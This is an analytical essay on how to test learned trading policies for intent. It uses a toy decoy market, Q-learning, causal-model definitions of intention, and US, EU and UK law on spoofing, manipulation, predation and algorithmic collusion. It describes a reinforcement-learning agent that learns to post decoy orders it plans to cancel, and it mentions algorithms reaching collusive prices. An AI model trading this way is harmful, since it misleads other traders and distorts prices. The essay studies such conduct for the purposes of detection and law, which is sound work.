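# Testing a learned policy for intent: causal and counterfactual definitions, and the economic rules that need them

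## Learned policies, causal models and a small worked market

Some economic rules forbid an act only when the person doing it has a certain purpose. The United States, for example, bans spoofing, which means placing an order on an exchange with the intent to cancel it before it executes. Placing and cancelling orders are both legal, and traders routinely do both. Programs now do much of this trading, and some learn by trial and error, from little more than a running score of profit and loss. Testing such a program for intent means finding out, from its behaviour or its inner workings, whether it does something in order to bring about a result. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed definitions of intention for this purpose, some exact enough to compute.

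Suppose two traders each send an order to buy 5,000 shares and cancel it ninety seconds later. The first wanted the shares, then read a profit warning and changed her mind. The second never wanted them; she had shares to sell, and hoped that other people would notice a big buyer, raise their bids and pay her more. Only the second has broken the rule, yet the exchange's records show the same order and cancellation for both. An investigator studying a person can look for a chat message or a colleague who remembers the plan, but a program that learned to trade by being rewarded for profit may leave no such evidence.

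### The decoy and the market maker

The decoy example, a small invented market, shows the difficulty precisely. An agent (a program that acts on its surroundings) must sell 100 shares. It can sell them directly, or it can first show a large buy order, the decoy, then sell the shares and withdraw the decoy. In 80% of cases, other traders take the decoy for real demand and the price rises by $0.05. In the other 20%, the price doesn't change. Without a decoy, the price never changes.

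The decoy also carries a risk. In 10% of cases, whether or not the price has moved, somebody sells to it before the agent can withdraw it. The agent then owns shares it has no use for and loses $10 getting rid of them. Measured against a plain sale, the decoy brings an expected gain of

100 × $0.05 × 0.8 − 0.1 × $10 = $4.00 − $1.00 = $3.00

while the plain sale, by the same reckoning, brings $0. An agent that responds only to money will show the decoy.

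Suppose the same market also has a market maker, a dealer who offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the gap between the two prices. This one has no stock of shares waiting for a better price. It posts a buy order of the same size, other traders react to it just as often, and in 10% of cases somebody sells to it. The dealer makes money when this happens, because it resells the shares at a profit of, say, $10, so its expected gain is $1.00. In the other 90% of cases it cancels the order. The two agents post the same order, move the price equally often and cancel equally often, so a surveillance system that counts cancellations cannot distinguish them. The one visible difference is that the first agent sells 100 shares while its buy order stands, but plenty of honest traders also have buy and sell orders in the market at the same time.

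### Programs with written intentions

If a programmer had written the decoy agent as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, anyone with the code could determine what it intended. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out an influential version of the design. The program keeps separate data structures for its beliefs about the current state of the world, its desires (the objectives it could pursue), and its intentions (the courses of action it has already chosen). On each pass through a loop, it reads new events, lists the options they open up, and adds some of those options to its intentions. It then carries out the next action that an intention calls for and removes whatever has succeeded or become impossible.

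A separate store of intentions lets a program keep to a plan without rethinking everything at every step, which would be too slow in a changing world. The program must still reconsider sometimes, or it will carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's main application was an air traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. Once its scheduling agent had chosen a landing order, it kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

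AgentSpeak is a language for writing such programs. A plan in it has a fixed form, which *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) lays out: a goal, then guard conditions that must hold, then a sequence of actions. A plan for the decoy might look like this:

```
+!sell_high : holding(100) & no_order_showing
    <- post_large_buy; sell(100); cancel_large_buy.
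```

The plan includes the cancellation before the order reaches the exchange. The program acts by executing that line, so the line can't be false in the way a comment can. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats intent as easy to determine for BDI agents, since their intentions can be read directly from the code.

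*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) automates a check of this kind. It uses a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of a program, to establish whether a BDI agent ever deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. Because the question concerns only the agent's beliefs and choices, the method needs no detailed model of the outside world and instead explores every combination of inputs the agent could receive. A regulator could presumably test a BDI trader for spoofing in the same way, by checking whether it ever posts an order that it already plans to cancel.

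All this depends on someone having written the plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) notes that in most BDI systems the plans are written in advance as fixed sequences of actions. The same survey counts dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning to the design. When a learned component chooses the action instead, the written plan no longer fully explains why the program acts.

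### Policies learned from reward

Reinforcement learning can produce a trader without anybody writing a plan. It produces a policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Given what the agent observes, the policy returns an action, or a probability for each available action. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After each action the environment returns a single number, the reward, and training changes the weights so that the total reward goes up. For the decoy agent the natural reward is profit in dollars, which can be specified without mentioning decoys.

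The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the goal as finding the policy π with the highest value

V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of rewards R from the starting state s₀ onwards when π picks the action aₜ in each state sₜ. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the expected total after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The agent does not know these quantities at the start, and many methods work by estimating them. One such method, Q-learning, keeps a value estimate for each action in each state and corrects it after every trial:

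Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward just received is r, the state that follows is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and η sets how far each trial moves the estimate.

In the decoy example each sale is a complete episode, so the term with γ drops out. The estimate for the decoy starts at 0, and η = 0.1. On the first trial the price rises and nobody sells to the decoy, so the reward is $5 and the estimate moves to 0.50. A second trial with the same outcome takes it to 0.95. On the third the price stays flat and somebody sells to the decoy, which costs $10, and the estimate drops to about −0.15. An agent that always chose the option with the higher estimate would now never try the decoy again, so training includes some random choices. Over thousands of trials, with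 a step size that shrinks, the estimate settles at 3.00. The estimate for the plain sale stays at 0, and the agent ends up showing the decoy every time.

Policy-gradient methods reach the same result by adjusting the weights directly, in whatever direction raises expected reward. If the network shows the decoy with probability p, its expected gain is 3p dollars, so training pushes p towards 1.

A policy is frozen once training stops and its weights no longer change. In the Q-learning version of the decoy agent, the frozen policy amounts to two numbers, 3.00 and 0. The 3.00 combines a $4 gain from the higher price with a $1 loss from unwanted purchases, but these parts can't be recovered from the total. Training would have produced the same number in a market where decoys didn't affect the price and nobody traded with them, if the exchange had paid a $3 rebate for posting large orders. The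 market maker's estimate of 1.00 also can't be used to tell where the money comes from.

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods are model-free, meaning they find a policy by trial and error without trying to learn a model of the environment. Model-based methods first learn to predict what each action leads to and then compute a policy from those predictions, for example by searching ahead. An inspector might therefore be able to examine a model-based trader's predictions, such as its forecast of the price after the decoy appears. A model-free trader has no explicit forecast, list of aims or sequence of steps, though whether a large network can learn to plan internally without being built to is an empirical question. Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out more generally that intentions are not explicitly present in learned agents. Reading the reward function does not help much either, because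 it specifies profit, which the decoy agent and the market maker both pursue.

### A causal model of the market

BDI theories do not apply well to agents like these. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that such theories usually treat intention as a primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Their alternative starts from the causal structure of the agent's situation, and so from what would have happened if the agent or the market had behaved differently.

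A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some of the variables are background factors, whose values come from outside the model with given probabilities. Every other variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. The decoy example needs two background factors. R is 1 if other traders react to a large buy order (probability 0.8) and S is 1 if a seller turns up who would trade with it (probability 0.1). D is 1 if the agent shows the decoy and 0 if it sells plainly. The rest follows:

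```
price rise    P = 0.05 × D × R
purchase      F = D × S
withdrawal    W = D × (1 − F)
gain          U = 100 × P − 10 × F
```

The model's diagram has one arrow for each direct cause. Two routes lead from the decision D to the gain U, one through the price rise P and the other through the purchase F. Arrows also run from R to P, from S to F, and from both D and F to the withdrawal W. No arrow leaves W.

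D has no equation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses models of this type, called influence models for short. They mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and they give the decisions no equations. A policy supplies the missing equation, which turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model. The paper allows only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy. Here, D is the full routine of showing the decoy, selling and withdrawing.

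A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background factors. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) call this a context in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The setting and the policy together determine every other value. The decoy example has four settings. The market maker has no shares to sell at the higher price, so the gain equation becomes U = 10 × F and the arrow from P to U disappears.

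| Others react (R) | Seller arrives (S) | Probability | Gain with decoy | Gain with plain sale | Market maker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.72 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| yes | yes | 0.08 | −$5 | $0 | $10 |
| no | no | 0.18 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| no | yes | 0.02 | −$10 | $0 | $10 |
| **Expected gain** | | | **$3.00** | **$0** | **$1.00** |

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Somebody who pours in kerosene and lights it can set the flame to low whatever the gas level. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same, because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and those that depend on it. Observing a change, however, can reveal its cause. In the decoy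 example, an observer who sees the price rise can infer that the agent showed a decoy, since nothing else in the model raises the price. If an experimenter raises the price directly, the rise is no evidence of whether the agent showed one.

Interventions separate the effects that the value estimate adds together. Fixing P at 0, so that the price never moves, turns the decoy's expected gain of $3 into a loss of $1. Fixing F at 0, so that nobody trades with the decoy, raises the expected gain from $3 to $4. For the market maker, fixing P at 0 makes no difference, and fixing F at 0 eliminates its profit.

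Counterfactuals concern a particular occasion. Working one out means finding the setting that fits what happened, changing the decision, and solving the equations again with the setting held fixed. If the agent showed the decoy, the price rose and nobody traded with it, then R was 1 and S was 0. With a plain sale in the same setting, the price would have stayed flat and the gain would have been $0. After a plain sale, however, the recorded values of P and F give no information about R or S, so even someone who knows the model perfectly can say only that a decoy would have raised the price with probability 0.8.

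In real markets the model is not perfectly known, and it is not always clear whose model to use. Ward and colleagues allow an influence model to describe either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. In the invented market, the two are the same by assumption. The agent's view is much harder to determine when the agent is model-free, because it never formed an explicit model of its market.

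The spoofing rule depends on the withdrawal W, which is an awkward variable. Both agents withdraw in 90% of cases, and withdrawing earns neither of them anything because the model has no arrow from W to U. In a finer model, where an order could stand for longer and run a growing risk of a trade, withdrawing would save the decoy agent from a loss. Even then, the agent's profit would come from the price rise, so anyone applying the rule to a learned policy has to decide whether the agent can intend a step that only removes the order after it has served its purpose.

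## Economic prohibitions that depend on intent

### The spoofing ban and the Coscia case

Congress banned spoofing in 2010. The offence requires an "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (U.S. Code, 2024). The clause just above it, on trading in an exchange's closing period, also covers "reckless disregard" for orderly trading, but the spoofing clause does not mention recklessness. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, concluded from this that recklessness alone is not enough for spoofing. Its guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), also excludes orders cancelled as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

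In 2015 a Chicago jury found Michael Coscia guilty of spoofing, the first conviction under the ban. He appealed and lost. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes a pair of programs that did roughly what the decoy agent does, in both directions. In one round of copper trading they offered five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's units), a little above the market, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and the five contracts sold. The programs next bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, they bought their five contracts, and they cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over some ten weeks the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million. He was sentenced to three years in prison.

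Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so the spoofing ban gave prosecutors no tangible way to distinguish him from other traders. The court replied that traders never intend spoofing orders to trade, unlike two lawful kinds of order that may also end in cancellation. A stop-loss order sells once the price reaches a chosen level, and a fill-or-kill order must trade in full at once or lapse. Traders design both to trade if the right events follow.

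This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because Coscia's programs also cancelled on conditions. They withdrew a large order when a set time had passed, usually some milliseconds, when part of it had traded, or when the small order on the other side had traded in full. An honest market maker who cancels on a timer is also using a condition. Ripple responds in a footnote that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders in every case, and that he used them to shift the market, not to trade. The distinction depends mainly on the second claim, about the orders' purpose.

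In the invented market, the decoy agent and the market maker withdraw on the same condition and equally often, but a purchase loses the decoy agent $10 and earns the market maker $10. A test based on the court's reasoning would therefore examine the purchase F and the price rise P at least as closely as the withdrawal W, though only W of the three is in the statute's definition. The prosecution must still prove that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it (an ulterior intent), but not that the market moved.

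Only some of the kinds of evidence used to prove Coscia's intent would be available against the owner of a learned agent. The jury in his case had evidence about the design of his programs and statistics about his trading. The design evidence included the three cancellation conditions and testimony from the programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". None of that would exist for a policy that learned from profit alone. The statistics showed that on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders. An investigator could compute the same figures for a learned agent, but the court said that no single piece of such evidence necessarily establishes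 spoofing. A learned agent also might not use two order sizes with two cancellation rates, the pattern that a compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia also traded, found unusual.

### Manipulating a price, on purpose or recklessly

Price manipulation is an older offence than spoofing and harder to prove. The CFTC and the courts have usually required proof that the accused was able to influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused it to be artificial, and that the accused specifically intended to do so. Specific intent means acting in order to bring about the result, so proving that the accused could have foreseen it is not enough.

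The CFTC lost a case on these elements in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). The trading firm DRW had repeatedly bid for an interest-rate contract in the minutes when the exchange set the contract's daily settlement price, and DRW made money when that price was higher. A New York judge found for DRW because its bids reflected what it believed the contract was worth. The judge also refused to call a price artificial merely because a trader had wanted to influence it. Showing that a learned policy posts orders because they move the price would therefore establish only part of the offence.

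Under the CFTC's Rule 180.2, attempted manipulation requires only the necessary intent and an overt act in furtherance of it, according to WilmerHale's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Sweeping New Rules to Prohibit Fraud* (2011). Unlike completed manipulation, it doesn't require proof of an artificial price, so a case depends almost entirely on intent.

Rule 180.1, which the agency adopted at the same time, has a lower threshold. It covers anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in connection with a swap, a commodity sale or a futures contract. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so great that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Lawyers at Clifford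 Chance argue that Congress borrowed the underlying statute's language from securities law, along with its standard for a guilty state of mind, and that the rule's wording could lead courts to misapply that standard.

The difference between intent and recklessness matters a good deal when a learned policy does the trading. An owner who reads a week of surveillance alerts and leaves the agent running may be reckless without having wanted it to place a decoy order. The inquiry then concerns what the owner knew. A test of the policy would still be useful evidence, mostly because an owner who has received a bad result can hardly claim ignorance.

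### Monopolies and low prices

US law also punishes attempts to monopolize a market. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court said a plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success. Firms generally want their rivals gone, so courts look for more than that wish to find specific intent, and they often infer it from conduct that would otherwise be hard to explain.

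One way to make the inference is the "no economic sense" test, which the Justice Department put to the Supreme Court in the *Trinko* case and the economist Gregory Werden defended at length in 2006. Conduct fails the test if it would make no economic sense for the firm apart from its tendency to eliminate or lessen competition. The test is counterfactual and closely resembles an intervention in a causal model. The decoy loses money on average when the price rise P is fixed at 0, so it makes no economic sense apart from its effect on the price.

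Conduct can pass the test even when most of its profit comes from misleading other traders. Suppose the exchange in the same market also paid a $3 rebate for posting a large order. The decoy's expected gain would be $6, of which $4 came from the higher price. With P fixed at 0, the decoy would still gain $2, so it would pass.

European law on predatory pricing relies less on intent. In *AKZO v Commission* (1991), the European Court of Justice considered how AKZO, a large Dutch chemicals company, had treated ECS, a small English rival that sold a bleaching agent to flour mills. When ECS began selling to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry, AKZO threatened to undercut its flour business unless it withdrew from plastics, and later carried out the threat. The court divided a dominant firm's prices into bands using two measures of cost. Average variable cost includes only costs that rise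 with output, such as materials and energy. Average total cost adds a share of fixed costs, such as buildings.

Suppose a dominant firm has an average variable cost of €6 and an average total cost of €10. If it charges €5, it loses money on every extra unit. The court reasoned that a dominant firm could have no interest in doing this except to eliminate competitors and raise prices later, so the price alone is enough to establish abuse. If the firm charges €8, the price is abusive only as part of a plan to eliminate a competitor, and the authority needs evidence of that purpose, such as AKZO's threats. The rule doesn't apply at €11, which is above average total cost.

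The presumption for the lowest band is a test of intent that uses only prices and costs. It suits a firm that chooses its prices deliberately. A pricing agent in training will sometimes try €5 because its training includes random choices, without targeting any competitor, so the same low price does not reveal its purpose.

A learned agent that prices in the middle band leaves no memo about a plan. The European court has since allowed another route. In *Post Danmark* (2012), the competition authority had not shown that the Danish postal company meant to drive out its rival, and the court directed attention to the actual or likely effects on competition. American courts have gone further in discounting purpose. Since *Brooke Group* (1993), a plaintiff must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the firm has a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. Proof of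 hostility towards a rival can't replace either requirement.

### Cartels and the need for an agreement

A cartel case depends on an agreement. Firms that agree on a price break the main US, EU and UK prohibitions whatever they hoped to gain, but firms that independently arrive at the same high price do not, even if they watch one another closely. European courts may consider the parties' intentions but don't need them to find a breach.

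Glad, who leads the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained in the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* how the department applies this to software. The typical arrangement has a hub, such as a company that sells pricing software, and spokes, which are the company's dealings with each customer. A criminal case also needs a rim, which is an agreement among the competing customers. Courts dismissed two lawsuits over hotel pricing software chiefly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim, but a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing case against the software company Yardi to proceed.

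Intent plays a small part in cartel law. Glad describes the Sherman Act, the main US cartel statute, as a general-intent crime: prosecutors must show that the defendants meant to do what they did, but not that they knew it was illegal. Measuring how strongly a pricing agent aims at high prices would miss the main element of the offence, which is an agreement. Two agents could each aim single-mindedly at high prices and reach them, as learning algorithms have done in simulations, without any agreement between their owners.

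The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acknowledges the gap in *AI and collusion* (2026), where one of four scenarios involves advanced systems that learn to coordinate in pursuit of profit "even without human intent to collude". The prohibition in UK law applies only to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of cooperation. However, the CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy problems that coordination causes there, without having to establish that the firms reached an understanding.

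### Two European laws on market abuse

The European Union's 2014 regulation and directive on market manipulation treat intent differently. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers a transaction or order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that holds the price at an artificial level. It expressly includes orders that algorithms place and cancel. Authorities do not have to prove a purpose under this part of the definition. The directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least in serious cases, but this requirement covers only intentional manipulation. The maximum prison sentence must be at least four years.

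The regulation seems well suited to learned agents because on its face it concerns only the orders and their effect on the price, but an authority may still have to ask what the agent or its owner wanted. In the invented market, the decoy agent and the market maker post identical orders, and anybody may sell to either of them. If one signal is false and the other true, the reason must be that the market maker wants the shares and the decoy agent doesn't. Coscia's lawyers argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because they too were real and open to anyone who wished to trade. The court answered that the orders could be real and still create an illusion of market movement.

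The regulation also has a defence for people who can show that they acted for legitimate reasons and in line with a market practice that the authorities have accepted. This defence makes the trader's reasons relevant again and moves the burden of proof to the trader. This considerably helps an authority facing an opaque policy, since the owner must now explain why the agent posted the order. An honest owner might find that hard, because the market maker's owner can say only that the agent was trained to make money unless there is some way to examine the policy.

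Alessio Azzutti argues in *AI trading and the limits of EU law enforcement in deterring market manipulation* (2022) that the European regime still rests on assumptions about human conduct. When a system learns by itself to manipulate a market, authorities may struggle to hold anyone liable, and penalties lose much of their deterrent effect.

### Whose intent should count

Suppose an American prosecutor has proved that the decoy agent shows its order so as to raise the price. The programmer rewarded the agent for profit, and the owner switched it on and saw it make money. Neither had heard of decoys. The spoofing ban requires intent on the part of a person, and nobody in this case seems to have had it. Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, expects many legal rules to fail in this way. If people can't tell how a system reaches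 its decisions or predict what it will do, its conduct is weak evidence of what they intended.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider whether the law could treat the machine itself as the offender. They focus on crimes that can't be traced to any sufficiently blameworthy person. On their account, a machine without feelings could qualify if it has states that function as intentions, such as by steering its behaviour towards an outcome. Punishing it might express condemnation of the harm and give developers a reason to take care. But a program can't understand a conviction, and punishing one would probably mean granting it some form of legal personality, with consequences well beyond criminal law. Abbott and Sarch conclude that modest changes to the law governing people, along with wider civil liability, would work better.

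The machine's intent could matter even if nobody punishes the machine. An American company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If courts extended this rule to software, they would attribute the agent's intent to the company, and a reliable test of the agent's policy for intent would be direct evidence of an element of the offence. The law has not taken that step. One worry is that a company can instruct and discipline an employee who knows the rules, whereas the decoy agent has never received any information about them.

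Courts have more experience with programmers than with learned policies. The leading case, *Quoine v B2C2*, was a contract dispute about knowledge, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault had emptied the order book on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's trading program fell back on a price that its programmer had set for such an event, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must be taken to have known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. The majority held that when a program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, what matters is what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the trade. The programmer had not foreseen such a mistake, so Quoine lost on this point. One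 judge dissented and would have considered how an honest and reasonable trader would have seen the trades.

Looking to the programmer's intent is sensible when the programmer chose the rule that produced the trade. A frozen policy can be just as deterministic, but nobody chose its rule. The inquiry would find that its programmer intended to reward profit, as did the programmer of the market maker. Even with ordinary software, the programmer may know little about how a customer will use it. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a trading tool for the convicted spoofer Navinder Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other counts, and the government dropped the case.

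In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions, and propose holding the people and companies that build and use them to objective standards instead. The law could, for instance, require reasonable care in designing and deploying a system, or presume that whoever is responsible for it intends its foreseeable consequences. Financial regulation already contains duties of this type. EU rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls ensuring that their systems can't be used for market abuse.

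Such duties remove the need to prove a guilty mind, but a finding of carelessness carries less blame than a finding of manipulation, and a firm that took every reasonable precaution may escape liability even if its agent cheated the market for months. Tests of intent are still useful under these duties because a firm has to know what to check for, and a reasonable check on a trading agent would include whether it profits by misleading others.

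The remaining option is to prohibit effects regardless of intent and hold whoever runs the system strictly liable. Victims would no longer need evidence of intent from an opaque policy, but some honest market makers would be liable for price movements they never sought. Bathaee opposes both strict liability and detailed transparency standards, arguing that they would burden small firms and hold back innovation. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box* proposes a sliding scale instead. Courts would keep the ordinary requirements of intent and causation where people supervise a system or can understand it, and relax them the more autonomous and opaque it is. This seems a reasonable compromise, though somebody would have to measure how opaque a policy is, and a better test for intent would itself make the policy less opaque.

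### What regulators said in 2026

American antitrust enforcers attribute intent to people. Glad said in a speech that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". In one example from the speech, a conspirator sends an autonomous agent to coordinate with other conspirators or their agents, and is liable for knowingly using a system to do what would be unlawful to do directly. Glad said that the speech did not preview a charging theory. The position covers people who use an agent as a tool, but not an owner who knew nothing. It also relies on logs. Every automated bid and every query to a language model leaves a record, so the department expects software to make cartels easier to detect.

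The CMA has taken a stricter line in consumer law, where intent matters less. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), its guidance for businesses, says that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance covers matters such as refunds and misleading prices, and does not extend this principle to cartels. In cartel cases, the CMA is still pursuing exchanges of information between firms. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* (2026) reports that in March the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive data through a pricing tool run by CoStar.

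The CFTC's new enforcement director named market manipulation and disruptive trading, the category that includes spoofing, among five priorities in a March speech (Yatter, Young and Federico, *New CFTC Enforcement Director Speaks on Priorities, Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, 2026). At a public forum on October 28, the agency's chair, Michael Selig, asked who is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions, whether its developer must register, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). A Turkish news report, *Kriptoda yapay zeka işlemlerini kim denetleyecek?*, adds that Selig wanted the answers to depend on what the software does, who controls the trading and what the economic relationship is. Selig was giving his own views and announced no new rule or timetable.

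### The outcomes a test would have to examine

Testing a policy for intent requires knowing which outcome must be intended, and this differs between rules. Evidence that an agent aims to raise a price is highly relevant to a manipulation charge but much less relevant to a cartel charge. For a spoofing charge, it must be combined with evidence about a later cancellation.

| Rule | Mental element | Outcome a test would have to examine |
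|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent, when placing the order, to cancel it before it trades | The later withdrawal, and whether the agent gains or loses if the order trades |
| US price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price | The change in price and its contribution to the agent's gain |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | The false impression on other traders, and what the responsible people knew about it |
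| US attempted monopolization | Specific intent to monopolize | Rivals' exit, or control over prices |
| EU predatory pricing (*AKZO*) | Presumed below average variable cost; a plan to eliminate a competitor between that and average total cost | The competitor's exit, in the middle band of prices |
| Cartels (US, EU, UK) | An agreement or concerted practice; for the US crime, intentional participation | An understanding between competitors |
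| EU Market Abuse Regulation, misleading orders | None to prove; legitimate reasons form part of a defence | The signal to other traders and the resulting price |
| EU criminal directive | Intention, at least in serious cases | The same signal or price, as something the accused intended |

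## Intention as the reason a policy was chosen

Each of these rules concerns an outcome, such as a higher price or a rival's exit, and a test must establish whether the agent acted to bring it about. Ward and colleagues illustrate their approach with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Bob would no longer want to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended the payment but not the loss of the car.

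More generally, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative policy would have been at least as good for the agent if the same outcome had been guaranteed under it. This defines direct intent, which covers ends and the means to them. It leaves out results that a person merely knew would follow, though criminal law sometimes treats those as intended too.

The idea suits a policy learned from reward because it doesn't require a written plan. Applying it requires a causal model, a measure of what is good for the agent, and at least one alternative to compare with the chosen policy.

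### From trolley problems to causal models

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, developed a version that a computer can calculate, to explain how people judge trolley problems. In these problems, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main line before the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop.

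Their method first finds the best foreseen outcome, which is the complete course of events under the agent's best policy for which utility multiplied by probability is highest. The method then removes variables from the model and recomputes the best policy. The agent intends the smallest set of variables whose removal changes the policy, at the values they have in the best foreseen outcome. Removing the death on the side track doesn't change the policy, so that death is a side effect. On the loop, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the person, because the collision stops the trolley, but doesn't intend the death.

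The researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side track, with different numbers of people on each line and sometimes the bystander's brother. Participants said whether the bystander had thrown the switch in order to kill those on the side track, and whether doing so was permissible. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. The fit is encouraging, but all 11 versions had the same track layout, so the experiment didn't vary whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which is the difference that matters for the decoy.

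The best foreseen outcome is also an unreliable starting point, because adding the same amount to every payoff can change which outcome is best. For the market maker, this is the outcome where other traders react and a seller arrives (0.08 × $10 = $0.80), so the market maker correctly counts as intending the purchase. If somebody also paid it a flat $100 whatever it did, its preferences would stay the same, but the best foreseen outcome would become the most common one, where nobody trades with the order (0.72 × $100 = $72, against 0.08 × $110 = $8.80). The market maker would then count as intending that nobody trade with it.

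Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner moved the idea to structural causal models in 2018 and fixed variables at chosen values instead of removing them. Under their definition, an agent *intends to affect* a set of variables O by an action if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

- If the variables in O′ had the values that the action would give them, some reference action would have at least as high an expected utility.
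- No smaller part of O′ would be enough for this.

The larger set O′ handles agents with more than one target. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If only one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Only guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason, so he intends to affect both. Requiring that no smaller part of O′ be enough to remove his reason excludes bystanders whose deaths don't matter to him.

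An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular results. An agent *intends to bring about* a value of O if it intends to affect O, considers that value a possible result of its action, and expects no higher utility from any other possible value.

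Requiring the best possible value is demanding. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but that it would be strange to say they intend to win it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that an agent may aim for a result that is just good enough.

The 2018 paper also defines an action as intended if the agent had an alternative and expected at least as much from the action as from any other. This is useful for agents in training because it excludes exploratory actions that the agent expected to be worse than another option. After its third trial, the Q-learning agent valued the decoy slightly below the plain sale. If a random exploratory choice had then made it show the decoy again, it would not have intended to do so.

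### The 2024 definition

Ward and colleagues argue that the 2018 definition fails for a recommender system that earns a reward when a viewer watches. The viewer is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches that preference or is addictive. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running. This is the best result for the recommender, but the recommender cannot cause it. By the 2018 definition, a recommender that shows addictive content intends to bring about only the watching that happens during sleep, and not the ordinary watching for which it chose the content.

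The example works only if watching while asleep is a separate outcome from ordinary watching, and a better one. Similar cases are easy to find in markets. Suppose there is a 1% chance of takeover news that raises the price by $1 whatever the agent does. The decoy agent would then intend to bring about the $1 rise, which it can't influence, but not the five-cent rise it produces with the decoy.

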